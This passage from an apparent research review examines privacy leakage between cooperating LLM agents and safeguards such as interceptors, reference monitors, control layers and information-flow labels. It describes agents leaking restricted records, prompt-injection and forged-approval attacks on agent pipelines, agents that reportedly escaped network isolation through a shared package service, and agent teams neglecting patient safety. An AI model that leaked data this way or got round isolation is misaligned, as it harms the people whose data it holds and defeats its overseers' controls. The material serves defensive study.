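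The rates also don't measure how much information leaks. A run would count as one leak whether the clinic's orchestrator mentioned that the patient's tablets make her drowsy or pasted her whole record into the message. El Yagoubi and colleagues designed a score that weights each leak by severity, but they did not report it because they recorded only whether a channel leaked, not which fields it leaked.

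They call their rates lower bounds because the language model that looks for reworded facts misses 7.4% of real leaks. But it also flags 4.8% of clean passages, and one flag is enough to count a whole run as leaking. If these errors were independent, a run with ten clean passages would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. The expert's review suggests the actual effect was much smaller, since only six of the 100 detected leaks were doubtful. Still, the true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

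El Yagoubi and colleagues report that 82% of leaks were reworded facts, which a search for known formats would miss. But their counts add up to only 226 leaks (18 planted markers, 24 known formats and 184 reworded facts), while more than 3,400 runs leaked, so they may have analysed only a sample. The split is plausible because it matches the results on the labelled test passages, but it is based on far less data than the rest of the study.

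All five models date from 2024, and the tests never had more than two agents. Wu and colleagues' four-agent tests show that information can also leak when an agent passes on what it received to another agent, which cannot happen in a pair. Longer chains may also make matters worse because instructions get lost. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user forbids certain steps, such as issuing a batch of payments without approval. A single agent took a forbidden step in at most 1% of tasks. Teams with one level of supervisors did so in 2.7%, and teams with three levels in 19.8%. These figures measure forbidden actions, not how often one agent over-shares with another. However, nearly half of the forbidden actions in the benchmark would send something outside the organisation, and a limit on who may see a diagnosis could be lost from a briefing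 as easily as a limit on payments.

### Safeguards on outputs and on messages

Developers can already reduce leaks by instructing agents to protect privacy, separating the agents' roles, or filtering what leaves the system. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared such safeguards on a separate set of scenarios without attackers. They included LlamaGuard and PromptGuard, Meta's models for screening a language model's inputs and outputs.

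| Safeguard | Final output leaked | Internal channels leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Privacy prompt | 19% | 29% |
| Role separation | 22% | 28% |
| Output filter | 1% | 31% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |

In this set, the outputs leaked more than the internal channels, which reverses the pattern in the main results. El Yagoubi and colleagues explain that they chose tasks with a lot of disclosure to stress the safeguards. That accounts for the 48%, but such tasks would presumably raise the internal rate too, and it is less than half the rate in the main experiment. It is safer to compare the rows with one another than with the earlier figures.

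The output filter almost eliminates leaks to the user but has no effect on leaks inside the system, because it is not installed there. This shows only that the filter's position matters. Someone could install a similar filter between the agents, as the researchers later did.

The privacy prompt is more informative because the agents do read it. It cut leaks in final outputs by 60% but barely reduced leaks in the internal channels, which went from 31% to 29%. The paper gives neither the number of scenarios in this comparison nor a margin of error, so the two-point drop may be chance. One plausible explanation is that a model applies an instruction to protect private data only to outsiders, and does not treat another agent on the same job as an outsider.

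Other researchers have had more success with prompts. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that work with a user's personal applications, and 12 of them leaked in more than half of the scenarios. Specific prompts lowered the leak rate by 33 to 36 points and made the agents 16 to 23 points more useful, so the agents were not protecting privacy by refusing to help. According to UKP Lab's page on the project, one prompt told the agent to read only the fields the task directly required, another gave it a four-part test that included whether the recipient was appropriate, and a third named the recipient and the norms that applied.

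These results concern what a single agent finally discloses, where the privacy prompt in AgentLeak also worked well. Neither study included an instruction for a coordinator to treat its own worker as a recipient with limited rights. Such an instruction might well help and would be easy to try.

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) found in *OMNI-LEAK* that orchestrated systems could leak sensitive data even with access control on the database.

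### Filtering the messages between agents

El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a filter, which they call an interceptor, for the internal channels. It reads each message between agents and each entry an agent writes to shared memory. It masks any sensitive field not on that channel's allowed list and blocks raw copies of the record. They tested it on 120 scenarios in CrewAI and LangChain, with attackers in two thirds of them.

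Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 6.8%). The agents completed 73.9% of tasks, down from 78.6%. If the clinic handled 100 requests a day, its staff would have about five more to finish by hand. El Yagoubi and colleagues expect healthcare providers to accept a drop of this size and makers of consumer products to resist it.

This is the best evidence in the paper that a check between agents can work, but the interceptor had a large advantage because the researchers gave it their experts' list of allowed fields and used the same kind of list to define a leak. It never had to determine what a worker needed. The test therefore shows that software can enforce a release decision once someone has made it correctly. A real clinic would have to produce the list for each new request, including those nobody anticipated.

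The drop in task success is also slightly puzzling. If the allowed fields are all that a task requires, masking the others should not make it fail. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that most of the failures came in scenarios where the agents legitimately needed to share data. The interceptor may have sometimes masked allowed data, which would be a false block (a filter stopping a legitimate release). Or perhaps the experts' lists left out data the agents needed. The clinic would need a better filter in the first case and a better list in the second, but the paper does not separate the two causes.

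Leaks in final outputs barely changed, from 8.2% before masking to 8.1% after. Presumably the agent that wrote the answer already had the data, so masking its messages to the other agent made little difference. A clinic that installed an interceptor would still need to check what it sends to patients.

Task success fell much further, to between 35% and 65%, when El Yagoubi and colleagues prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data in a separate set of 50 scenarios. More selective methods may avoid most of this loss. *ToolMinimize* rewrites an agent's tool calls to remove unneeded private details. In 15 delegation scenarios, exposure fell to zero by its own measure, and every task was completed. Fifteen scenarios are too few to establish much, but they suggest that the loss in the interceptor test is not inevitable.

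### Have newer models solved the problem?

Later studies use newer models, but their rates are hard to compare with AgentLeak's because each study has its own tasks and its own definition of a violation. Lahjouji and Colaco consider this the field's main gap. They found no benchmark that tests an agent under a single privacy policy everywhere it handles data.

*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) followed a personal assistant through 62 tasks for a fictional user named Emma. In one task, Emma asks the assistant to tell her manager that she is ill. It needs her manager's address and the times of her meetings, but her calendar and inbox also contain a fertility appointment and emails about IVF. The researchers recorded every transfer of information and described it by Nissenbaum's five parameters. They tested seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus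 4.5. Depending on the model, the final message contained something inappropriate in 24% to 40% of scenarios, while 82% to 94% had at least one inappropriate transfer along the way.

These tests used only one agent, so none of the transfers went to another agent. Most of the violations came from Emma putting too much into her request or a tool returning more than the agent needed, rather than from the agent itself. A better model cannot stop Emma from over-sharing and can only partly prevent tools from returning too much. At the clinic, the orchestrator gets all eight fields from a single lookup, so it has far too much information before it sends any message.

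The higher figures also depend on how violations are detected. With GPT-5, a keyword search found violations during the task in 53% of scenarios, while a language model that considered the context found them in 82%. Keyword searches miss reworded facts, so the 82% figure may be closer to the truth, but the paper reports no comparison with human judges.

*PiSAs* tested more recent models with several agents at once. In each of its 265 scenarios, colleagues share a system of agents, and one person's agent must gather facts that the others hold to make a decision, such as who should take on a piece of work or whether a patient can go home. Every scenario has a solution that respects privacy. The benchmark counts a violation if an agent shares a fact that the decision does not require, or if any fact reaches a user who has no right to it. All the agents had a strongly worded instruction to protect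 privacy.

The results for two of the eight models show what happens when the same task goes to a single agent, to a team with a coordinator, or to a team of peers that contact one another directly:

| Model and arrangement | Inappropriate facts shared | Hidden facts that reached the wrong user | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, single agent | 40.3% | n/a | 98.7% | 83.3% |
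| Claude Fable 5.1, coordinator | 18.1% | 13.0% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, peers | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, single agent | 19.3% | n/a | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, coordinator | 15.6% | 16.6% | 78.4% | 33.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, peers | 11.9% | 13.1% | 69.4% | 41.9% |

PiSAs reports the share of facts that leaked, whereas AgentLeak counts a whole run as leaking if a single field gets out, so the difference between 18.1% and 68.8% doesn't show that the problem has shrunk. In PiSAs, between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and the arrangement, but this range overstates the privacy problem, because a run also failed if the agents missed one needed fact. The violation rates are also somewhat high, because PiSAs ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of the three.

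Teams shared fewer inappropriate facts than single agents did, largely because they shared less of everything. As they withheld more, they also gathered fewer of the facts they needed. GPT-6 Astra made the correct decision in 76.3% of cases when working alone but in only 33.7% with a coordinator. This trade-off was avoidable, since each scenario has a solution without violations, but the agents had trouble telling which facts to pass on.

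PiSAs also shows which kinds of fact agents over-share. A single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol almost never shared personal details unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it shared 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision, and 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact the task required. The clinic patient's remark about her tablets is in the last group. On this evidence, a current model would probably omit her unpaid balance from the briefing but could easily include the remark about her tablets.

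Giving the agents memory exposed more hidden facts to users, even when it reduced violations in the agents' messages. With GPT-5.6 Sol in a team of peers, a mixture of private and shared memory helped the agents gather more of what they needed. Under the strongest privacy prompt, the share of inappropriate facts in their messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, because they could look things up instead of asking. But users could now read facts in the shared store that should have stayed hidden from them. The share of hidden facts exposed to the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the prompt, an increase that monitoring only the messages would have missed.

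Filters that decide for themselves what to remove also helped, but with a greater loss of usefulness than the interceptor. With a single agent on GPT-5.6 Sol, two such filters, Privasis and PrivacyChecker, reduced inappropriate facts from 24.8% to about 6%. The share of needed facts that got through also fell, from 97.0% to 74.6% with Privasis and 77.9% with PrivacyChecker. This loss of about 20 points can't be compared directly with the interceptor's 4.7, because it measures facts gathered rather than tasks completed, but it gives some idea of how much harder filtering is without a list of allowed fields.

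Some tasks have no solution that keeps everything private. *MAGPIE* (2025) consists of 200 negotiations, over matters such as academic admissions and the division of resources, in which private information is essential to the task. Suppose the agents of two clinics compete for the last slot on a shared scanner. Each can strengthen its patient's claim by disclosing how ill she is, and if neither discloses anything, they can't tell who needs the scan more. Nobody can write the list of allowed fields beforehand, because the right amount to reveal depends on what the other side says.

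An agent can also disclose data to the wrong person by relying on another agent with more access. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company in which an employee asks one agent a question, and that agent passes it to a specialist agent that can read restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs across ten models, restricted information reached an employee who had no right to it. The researchers designed the workflow to make this failure possible, so their rates do not show how common it is in practice.

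As in earlier tests, the agents protected the most obviously secret information. In the 30 runs about personnel matters, they never revealed anyone's pay, but they revealed performance ratings in 21 runs and, also in 21, whether someone was on a performance improvement plan or a watch list. Newer models were not consistently safer. Four of the ten models, including Grok 4.3 and Mistral Large 3, leaked in all nine of their runs, while Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest, leaked in one.

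The specialist could check what the employee was allowed to see, but did not do so in any of the 90 runs. When the specialist disclosed something, the first agent passed it on in 70 of 73 cases. Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow to pass the employee's permissions along with the request. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information reached the employee. By a rough measure of task completion, the agents still answered the question every time.

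## Why put the check outside the orchestrator?

A control layer is a component outside the agents and the orchestrator's planning that makes and enforces release decisions. It adds software and some delay, and it wrongly blocks some messages, so a tidier design isn't enough to justify it. A clinic could instead tell its orchestrator to check the hand-offs. The orchestrator already has the task in its context, picks the recipient and writes the briefing, so adding a line to its instructions would take almost no extra work.

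"Outside" here means outside the language model that plans the work. The control layer can run on the same computer and even in the same software package, as long as the model can't skip or rewrite it.

### The reference monitor

The argument for separation goes back at least to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers and worried that one of them might write a program to take over the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the recommendations of a panel of experts, who built their approach on the reference monitor, a small trusted program that every relevant action must pass through. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor looks up whether the program's user has permission. The permissions can form a grid with users down the side and files along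 the top, much like the clinic's table of fields and workers.

Anderson requires the monitor to be tamper-proof, to always run, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without complete analysis and testing, nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

A consequence of the second requirement, Anderson argues, is that any program allowed to act without the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and fully testable. An orchestrator that can send data unchecked would have to meet both conditions, but it is a language model with too many parameters for anyone to test completely, and the text it reads can change what it does.

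Anderson uses a Honeywell computer of the time to show how an ordinary system fails. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check whenever it did a job for the program. The operating system couldn't be relied on as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify and testers had broken into it repeatedly.

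*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. It mainly recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing security rules around it. The paper also explains why the old design doesn't fully carry over to agents. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets its task in everyday language, and the task can change halfway through, so its permissions have to be worked out while it runs. A reference monitor can stop the clinic's notifier from receiving a diagnosis, but it can't determine whether the notifier needs the diagnosis for a new kind of request.

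### Deciding and enforcing

Security engineers handle this by splitting the job between two components. In the terminology of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a policy decision point determines whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision. At the clinic, the enforcement point would be code that delivers messages between agents. Before delivering a message, it would query the decision point, which might hold the clinic's table.

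One decision point can serve several enforcement points. The clinic would need them on messages, shared memory, tool calls and the results workers send back, because a check on messages alone would leave the other routes unchecked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a monitor to be spread out like this if its parts together cover every relevant action.

The split also makes Anderson's third requirement easier to meet, at least in part. Code that holds a message until it is approved can be short enough to test thoroughly, even if the component that approves messages is large and unpredictable. The code can also fail closed, delivering nothing if no answer comes. But even a perfectly reliable enforcement point will carry out bad decisions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that when a language model makes the decisions, nobody can specify exactly what it will allow, so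 nobody can prove that it will follow the intended policy.

### The pull of the task

The first reason to separate the check is that developers judge an orchestrator by the tasks it finishes. If it leaves out the appointment type, the scheduler books the wrong slot and somebody notices, but if it includes the diagnosis, the booking goes through as usual. Developers who tune prompts or train models on completed tasks will therefore correct the omission far more often than the disclosure. The automatic search by Li and colleagues, which rewrites hand-off rules to maximise task reward, would miss such disclosures for the same reason.

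However, developers could count disclosures in the reward. The argument therefore supports measuring disclosures, which a developer can do with or without a separate component. A control layer can also block too much. If its designers judge it only on leaks, it will look best when it blocks everything.

A separate check lets the clinic tighten disclosure without changing the agents that do the work, then count how many more bookings fail. If one set of instructions governs both planning and disclosure, it is harder to tell whether a change to planning or to disclosure caused the extra failures.

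### Text from outsiders

Instructions hidden in text from outsiders can manipulate an orchestrator as well as its workers. If the orchestrator also decides what to release, an attacker who manipulates it controls both the plan and what gets released.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a later component re-checks an approval instead of trusting it. In the pipeline, a Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, which retrieves documents, then to a Validator, which approves or rejects the task, and finally to an Executor, which acts on a database of email records. The researchers wrote 36 safe tasks and 24 unsafe ones and ran them all three times.

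In one attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. Without protection, the Executor carried out every unsafe task. When the researchers made the Executor verify a signed token and check each request against a separate policy, it carried out none of them, even though the attack still bypassed the Validator's review every time.

The token added no protection in this test, because the attacker had the signing key. The results with the token alone were the same as with no protection, and the results with the policy alone were the same as with both. A signature shows where an approval came from, not whether the action is allowed.

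The perfect score is less impressive because the main policy contained the same right answers that the researchers used for scoring. They also stopped every unsafe task with a handwritten list of permitted actions, but they had written the tasks themselves. The study covers actions on a database rather than data sent to another agent. Still, it shows that a compromised reviewer need not compromise the outcome if a correct policy exists and something enforces it.

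The policy check resisted the attack because it never saw the retrieved documents, so an attacker had no way to put text in front of it. Moving the check into a separate program would help much less if that program were another language model reading the same text. This makes release decisions difficult, because something has to recognise that a sentence about drowsiness discloses medication. The clinic can use a check that reads messages and might be fooled by them, or one that ignores the wording and depends on someone having identified the sensitive data beforehand.

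In Safin and colleagues' second attack, a retrieved document contained a fake approval. The Validator approved no unsafe tasks, but it rejected 49.1% of the safe ones, apparently because the fake approval made them look suspicious. The researchers then added an Observer, another call to the same model, which read the text and removed such claims before the Validator saw them. This cut the share of safe tasks rejected to 7.4%. The Validator now approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped those. The fake approvals were blatant, so the Observer might do worse against a subtle attacker. Still, this is a sensible division of labour, because the Observer keeps the system usable and safety doesn't depend on it.

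### Rules that drop out of the context

Suppose the clinic tells its orchestrator at the start of a long session never to send a diagnosis to an outside company. Forty messages later, without any attack, the software that assembles the model's context runs short of space and drops the oldest material, including the rule.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies this problem in *Ghost in the Context*. A rule can disappear, or it can survive in a weaker form, as when "delete release files only if verification succeeds" becomes "clean up files when appropriate". It can also keep its wording but apply to the wrong thing, as a rule about "this record" might after the conversation has moved to another patient.

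Santos-Grueiro took histories from two agent toolkits, AutoGen and OpenHands, and calculated whether a rule would still be there when the model was about to act. The AutoGen histories supplied 1,672 such moments from customer-service tasks, and the OpenHands histories supplied 324 from five software tasks. The calculation varied the pressure on space,

ρ = T / B,

where T is the amount of ordinary material competing for a place in the context and B is the space available for it. At ρ = 1 the material just fits. The table gives the share of cases in which the rule survived intact.

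| Method of trimming | Where the rule was stored | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, limit on length | Protected instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, limit on length | Ordinary history | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keep beginning and end | Ordinary history | 43% | 15% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keep recent messages | Ordinary history | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| OpenHands, drop old material | Protected instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
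| OpenHands, drop old material | Ordinary history | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarise | Ordinary history | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Rules in the protected part of the context always survived, and rules in the ordinary history usually didn't. But Santos-Grueiro created the pressure on context space artificially. In the original runs, ρ never rose above 0.113, so the histories were far from filling the space. The figures don't show how often real systems lose rules, or how often developers keep them in the ordinary history.

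Santos-Grueiro points out that a missing rule doesn't prove unsafe behaviour. In a separate test with five models, none of 90 runs produced an unsafe proposal, but the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of them. If models without the rule acted unsafely 10% of the time, there would still be about a one in eight chance of seeing no unsafe proposals in 20 independent runs. The tool descriptions also contained hints about the policy in every run, so the models may have picked up the rule from there. In a less controlled exercise where the rule was removed by hand, models from three families did make unsafe proposals to disclose documents.

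The remedy is for ordinary code to insert every rule that currently applies before each call to the model, check that they all fit, and stop if they don't. In 25 of 48 test cases, a system that inserted what it could went ahead with incomplete rules, but stopped once the check was added. Santos-Grueiro also sketches a fuller design called ControlCapsule, which tracks where each rule came from and what it applies to, but reports no measured advantage over the simpler method.

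The risk of losing rules from the conversation is a reason to store them elsewhere, but a developer could do that with code in the orchestration software, so it doesn't by itself require a separate decision-maker. A control layer provides the same protection automatically because it keeps its rules in its own storage. It also covers cases where the model breaks a rule that is still in its context.

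### A record of each decision

The last main argument for a separate layer is that it can leave a record that others can audit. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a layer that converts each action an agent proposes into a standard form, then permits, denies or defers it, for example until a person approves. The layer records each decision with the version of the rules and a fingerprint of the system's state at the time. Each record includes a code calculated from the previous record, so later tampering would show.

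A check outside the orchestrator lets an auditor replay old decisions. If the clinic decides that its scheduler should no longer receive appointment types, it can run last month's requests against the new rule and count the bookings the rule would have affected. Replay works because the check always gives the same answer for the same request, rules and state, whereas the orchestrator's model might give a different answer if asked again.

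Orchestration software can also keep logs, and a developer can protect them from alteration. But a log of messages shows only what went where, not which rule permitted a release or whether anyone considered if it should be allowed. The control layer's log could itself become another copy of the patient's record. For most purposes, the clinic can avoid this by recording that it refused to send "diagnosis" to the notifier, without recording what the diagnosis was.

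A layer that applies fixed rules need not add much delay. Faramesh took 2.24 milliseconds for a typical decision on a laptop-class computer, and 95% of decisions took less than 9.61 milliseconds. The claim that Faramesh is impossible to bypass has weaker support. Attempts to bypass it failed in Fatmi's tests, but the software that carried out the actions was built to demand a permit. Even without deliberate bypass attempts, Fatmi's coverage figure of 0.9993 implies that about seven in 10,000 attempted actions ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test.

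### Can orchestration authorise anything?

Fatmi also makes the much stronger claim that coordination frameworks make "execution-time refusal structurally impossible within orchestration layers". If this were true, the check would have to go outside the orchestrator.

Fatmi places orchestration in "reasoning space", where it turns an agent's reasoning into a proposed action. Fatmi then says that orchestration treats every proposal as acceptable and has no function that takes the action, the rules and the state of the system and returns a decision. It follows that orchestration can't refuse anything. But these two properties are just part of how Fatmi defines orchestration, so if someone added such a function to an orchestrator, the definition wouldn't count it as orchestration.

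Actual toolkits don't fit the definition. OpenAI's input filters run after the model has chosen a handoff and before the next agent receives anything, and the function that wraps a LangChain worker could refuse the call. Fatmi partly concedes the point by saying that nobody could derive the boundary from orchestration without reintroducing it under another name. A more modest claim is still correct. Planning an action and authorising it are different functions, and a system that can only plan actions can't refuse them.

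Faramesh also leaves a gap in hand-offs between agents. It checks actions with external effects, at the boundary between the agents and the outside world. A message from the clinic's orchestrator to its scheduler changes nothing outside, so it would presumably pass unchecked. To use Faramesh for release decisions, a designer would have to treat each hand-off as an action to be checked.

Adimulam and colleagues take the opposite view and put a policy unit inside the orchestration layer, next to the planning unit. In their example of a lender, this unit supplies the lending regulations and risk limits, and other components make sure that service agents enforce them.

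A policy unit inside the orchestrator could work well. If it is code that every hand-off must pass through and no agent can alter, it is a control layer wherever it appears in the architecture diagram. It also has easy access to the plan, which an external layer would have to obtain. But if the policy unit is a paragraph in the planning model's instructions, or if enforcement depends on an agent's judgement, it has the weaknesses described above. The diagram doesn't show which of these a system has.

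### Fixed forms and better models

For routine work, a fixed form for each hand-off may be the best option, since a few lines of code can reject anything the form has no field for. Such code can satisfy all three of Anderson's requirements more convincingly than most control layers. But the developer chooses the form's fields before knowing the request. When the insurer unexpectedly asks for a diagnosis, the form either has no field for it or has one that is open for every patient. A clinic could sensibly use forms for bookings and keep a more flexible check for everything else.

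Better-behaved models would also reduce the need for a check, and model choice has already made a large difference to how much agents leak. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that well-behaved models leave less for other defences to do, but argues against relying on them alone. Instructions in everyday language are ambiguous, and a model can respond differently to the same request on different runs. People can explain a decision based on an explicit rule by pointing to the rule. They can also tighten the rule and know that it still forbids everything it did before, which nobody can promise about a retrained model.

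More capable models create a problem for the control layer too, because they may find ways around it. In the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, developers had isolated the agents from one another and restricted their network access, but all the agents could use a shared service for downloading software packages. The agents used it to communicate and to reach the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure to apply the old principles, since the restrictions covered direct connections and missed an indirect one. That diagnosis is fair, but the incident also shows how hard it is to cover every route in a large system. Anderson warned that security added to an existing system was unlikely to work, and his warning applies to a control layer added to agents that already share files and memory.

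### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

A developer could also make the agents check one another, or give the whole job to a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight coders all running on the same model. In one task they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between them.

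Sepsis-detection programs built by teams of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only one to five for two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So a developer can't predict how a team of agents will behave from how the model behaves alone.

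The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the results of the recommender task less well.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Two other measures did better in the sepsis task. The share of cases caught rose by about 15 points on average when the project manager first wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and by 26 points when the manager made one coder responsible for safety and allowed that coder to change anyone's work. With both measures it rose by 32 points, and only this combination reliably brought the teams back to the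 level of single agents.

These results give some support to keeping the check inside the team, since the document came from the coordinator, the safety lead was an ordinary agent, and both were useful. But the results count against simply giving every agent a general duty to look out for problems. A clinic that asks its scheduler and notifier to watch each other's messages shouldn't expect much from it. In a further test, on writing consulting proposals, the researchers put an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation and gave it authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, this alone produced more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

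These experiments show the value of clear responsibility, but none included an attacker, so they did not test resistance to tampering. They also did not measure whether agents over-shared data, and they used only Anthropic models.

The comparison also favours using one agent where one is enough. A single agent has no hand-offs to check and no other agent to leave the problem to. But it holds all the data in one context, so one malicious letter could expose all of it. The clinic would also still have to check what the agent sends to patients and outside companies. Using a single agent doesn't help when the clinic's agent has to deal with one that belongs to an insurer.

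### What an introspection layer can inspect

Control layers go by several names. "Policy layer" emphasises the rules. "Control plane" is more confusing, because Adimulam and colleagues use it for orchestration itself, while Fatmi uses it for a layer that restrains what agents do. An introspection layer is a control layer that examines activity inside a workflow before deciding on a release. It examines the agents' traffic and records, not the language models' internal calculations.

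The layer would find a diagnosis on its way to the notifier by inspecting the message and any attached files. To spot a transitive disclosure, it also needs the task plan, which shows what the recipient is supposed to do and where its output goes next. To spot a cumulative disclosure, such as the "two-hour infusion", it needs the recipient's history. The layer should keep its own list of what it has released to each agent, since an agent's memory may be incomplete. It also needs to know what the agent has looked up for itself.

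All this gives the introspection layer access to more information than most components in the system, which is a drawback in a privacy safeguard. An attacker who broke into it could learn more than from any single worker. The clinic can limit the damage by having the layer keep the names of the fields it has released and delete their contents.

The layer can also read the reasons that agents give. If the notifier asks for the patient's diagnosis "to word the reminder sensitively", that reason is only weak evidence that it needs the diagnosis. The same model that is trying to complete the task wrote the reason, and language models can produce a plausible reason for nearly any request. If an attacker has influenced the notifier, the attacker has in effect written the reason. Even without an attacker, the notifier may lack the information to tell that a plain reminder would do.

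Fatmi's layer discards such explanations before deciding. Santos-Grueiro similarly argues that authority has to come from a source the system can verify, such as a confirmation from the user, and never from text that sounds official. Discarding explanations may go too far for release decisions, because the layer can use an explanation to work out what to check. The clinic's layer could look up whether the patient asked for reminders that mention her condition. If she did, it can release the diagnosis because she asked for it; otherwise, the notifier's explanation shouldn't change the decision.

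## How do labels on data decide what may move between agents?

A filter that reads the clinic's messages has to recognise that a sentence about drowsiness reveals a medication. Information-flow control, a method developed in the 1970s, avoids this problem by labelling data as it enters the system. Anything derived from the data inherits the label, however much an agent rewords it. Before a message reaches a recipient, a program checks the message's label against what that recipient may receive, without interpreting the text.

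The mark is a label, a tag that travels with data and records how sensitive it is. Suppose the clinic labels its opening hours "public", names and appointment times "booking", and diagnoses and medication "medical". In order of sensitivity,

public ⊑ booking ⊑ medical,

where ⊑ means that the label on the right is at least as strict as the one on the left. Each worker has a label too, which sets the strictest data it may receive. The notifier's label is "booking", so it may receive a name but not a diagnosis. A text that combines data with different labels takes the strictest of them. A reminder that gives both the appointment time and the diagnosis is therefore "medical", and the notifier can't have it.

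A single scale of sensitivity is too simple for the clinic, because the scheduler needs the patient's available times and the insurance checker needs her insurance number, but neither item is clearly more sensitive than the other. *Filament* (2026), which describes a label system for the programming language Rust, uses a diamond of labels for such cases, with "public" at the bottom, A and B side by side above it, and AB at the top. Data derived from an A item and a B item gets the label AB, and only a recipient cleared for both A and B may have it.

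In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) get a similar effect by making each label a list of permitted readers. Data derived from two items may go only to readers on both lists, and an agent may send a message only if every recipient is on the message's list. The clinic could turn each row of its table into such a list. The list for the appointment type would name the scheduler and the insurance checker, and the list for the diagnosis would name no worker. Labels can track trustworthiness in the same way, so that anything derived from an untrusted source counts as untrusted.

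Labels deal well with transitive disclosure, where an agent passes on data it received to another agent that shouldn't see it. If the scheduler copies the appointment type into its notes for the notifier, the notes inherit the appointment type's list of permitted readers. The notifier isn't on that list, so the program blocks the notes, even if nobody foresaw this route when the orchestrator briefed the scheduler.

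Labels are much weaker against cumulative disclosure. They allow the scheduler to receive both "every third Tuesday" and "two-hour infusion", so they also allow it to receive a text that combines them, even though the two details together suggest cancer treatment. *SafeFlow* (2026), which applies labels across a workflow of several agents, extends the set of labels to cover this kind of aggregation. But whoever adds a label has to specify beforehand what counts as evidence for it.

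### When a model reads a secret

In an ordinary program, an engineer can follow a value from one variable to the next and label each variable separately. A language model processes its context as one stream, and any word in its output could depend on any word in that context. Costa and colleagues therefore give the model's response the combined label of everything in its context.

Suppose the clinic's orchestrator looks up the patient's record and reads the diagnosis. Its context is now labeled "medical". When it then tells the notifier that the appointment is on Tuesday at three, the program blocks the message because the notifier is cleared only for "booking". The message contains nothing medical, but the program can't determine that without interpreting the text. Rewording the message doesn't help, and neither does reading something harmless, since combining data can only make a label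 stricter. The orchestrator can't message the notifier while it keeps this context.

Lists of permitted readers add to the problem. Under the clinic's table, the phone number may go only to the notifier and the available times only to the scheduler. No worker is on both lists, so an orchestrator that has read both fields can't brief any worker, even if it has never seen the diagnosis. If the clinic applied the scheme strictly, it couldn't carry out its most routine request.

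This spread of sensitive labels, until most of a system's work is restricted, is called label creep. Some researchers try to limit it by labelling less than the whole context. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds which messages influenced a response and then has the model rewrite the response from those messages alone, so it can't repeat a diagnosis from a message that was left out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests soft labels, which would record how much an output reveals about a sensitive input instead of only whether it might reveal something. *GIF* (2026) estimates this influence token by token (a word or part of a word). For "Tuesday at three", the estimated influence of the diagnosis should be close to zero. However, GIF passes its estimates to a language model, which allows or denies the action, so the clinic would be relying on that model's judgement instead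 of a strict rule.

### Does the arrangement of agents matter?

Each agent has its own context, so dividing work among agents could keep a sensitive label from spreading. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test how much this helps. They generated 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, in which some calls needed the results of others, and distributed the calls among five agents. A few of the calls were sensitive. An agent got the sensitive label if it made a sensitive call or received data from an agent that already had the label. Nothing in the simulation could remove a label.

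They measured lost utility as

L = (tool calls that are sensitive or made under a sensitive label) / (all tool calls).

Some of this loss is unavoidable. If four of the 20 calls are sensitive, L can't fall below 20%. Gregory and colleagues therefore also calculated the excess loss, the difference between L for a given network and L for an ideal network in which any two agents that need to exchange data have a direct link.

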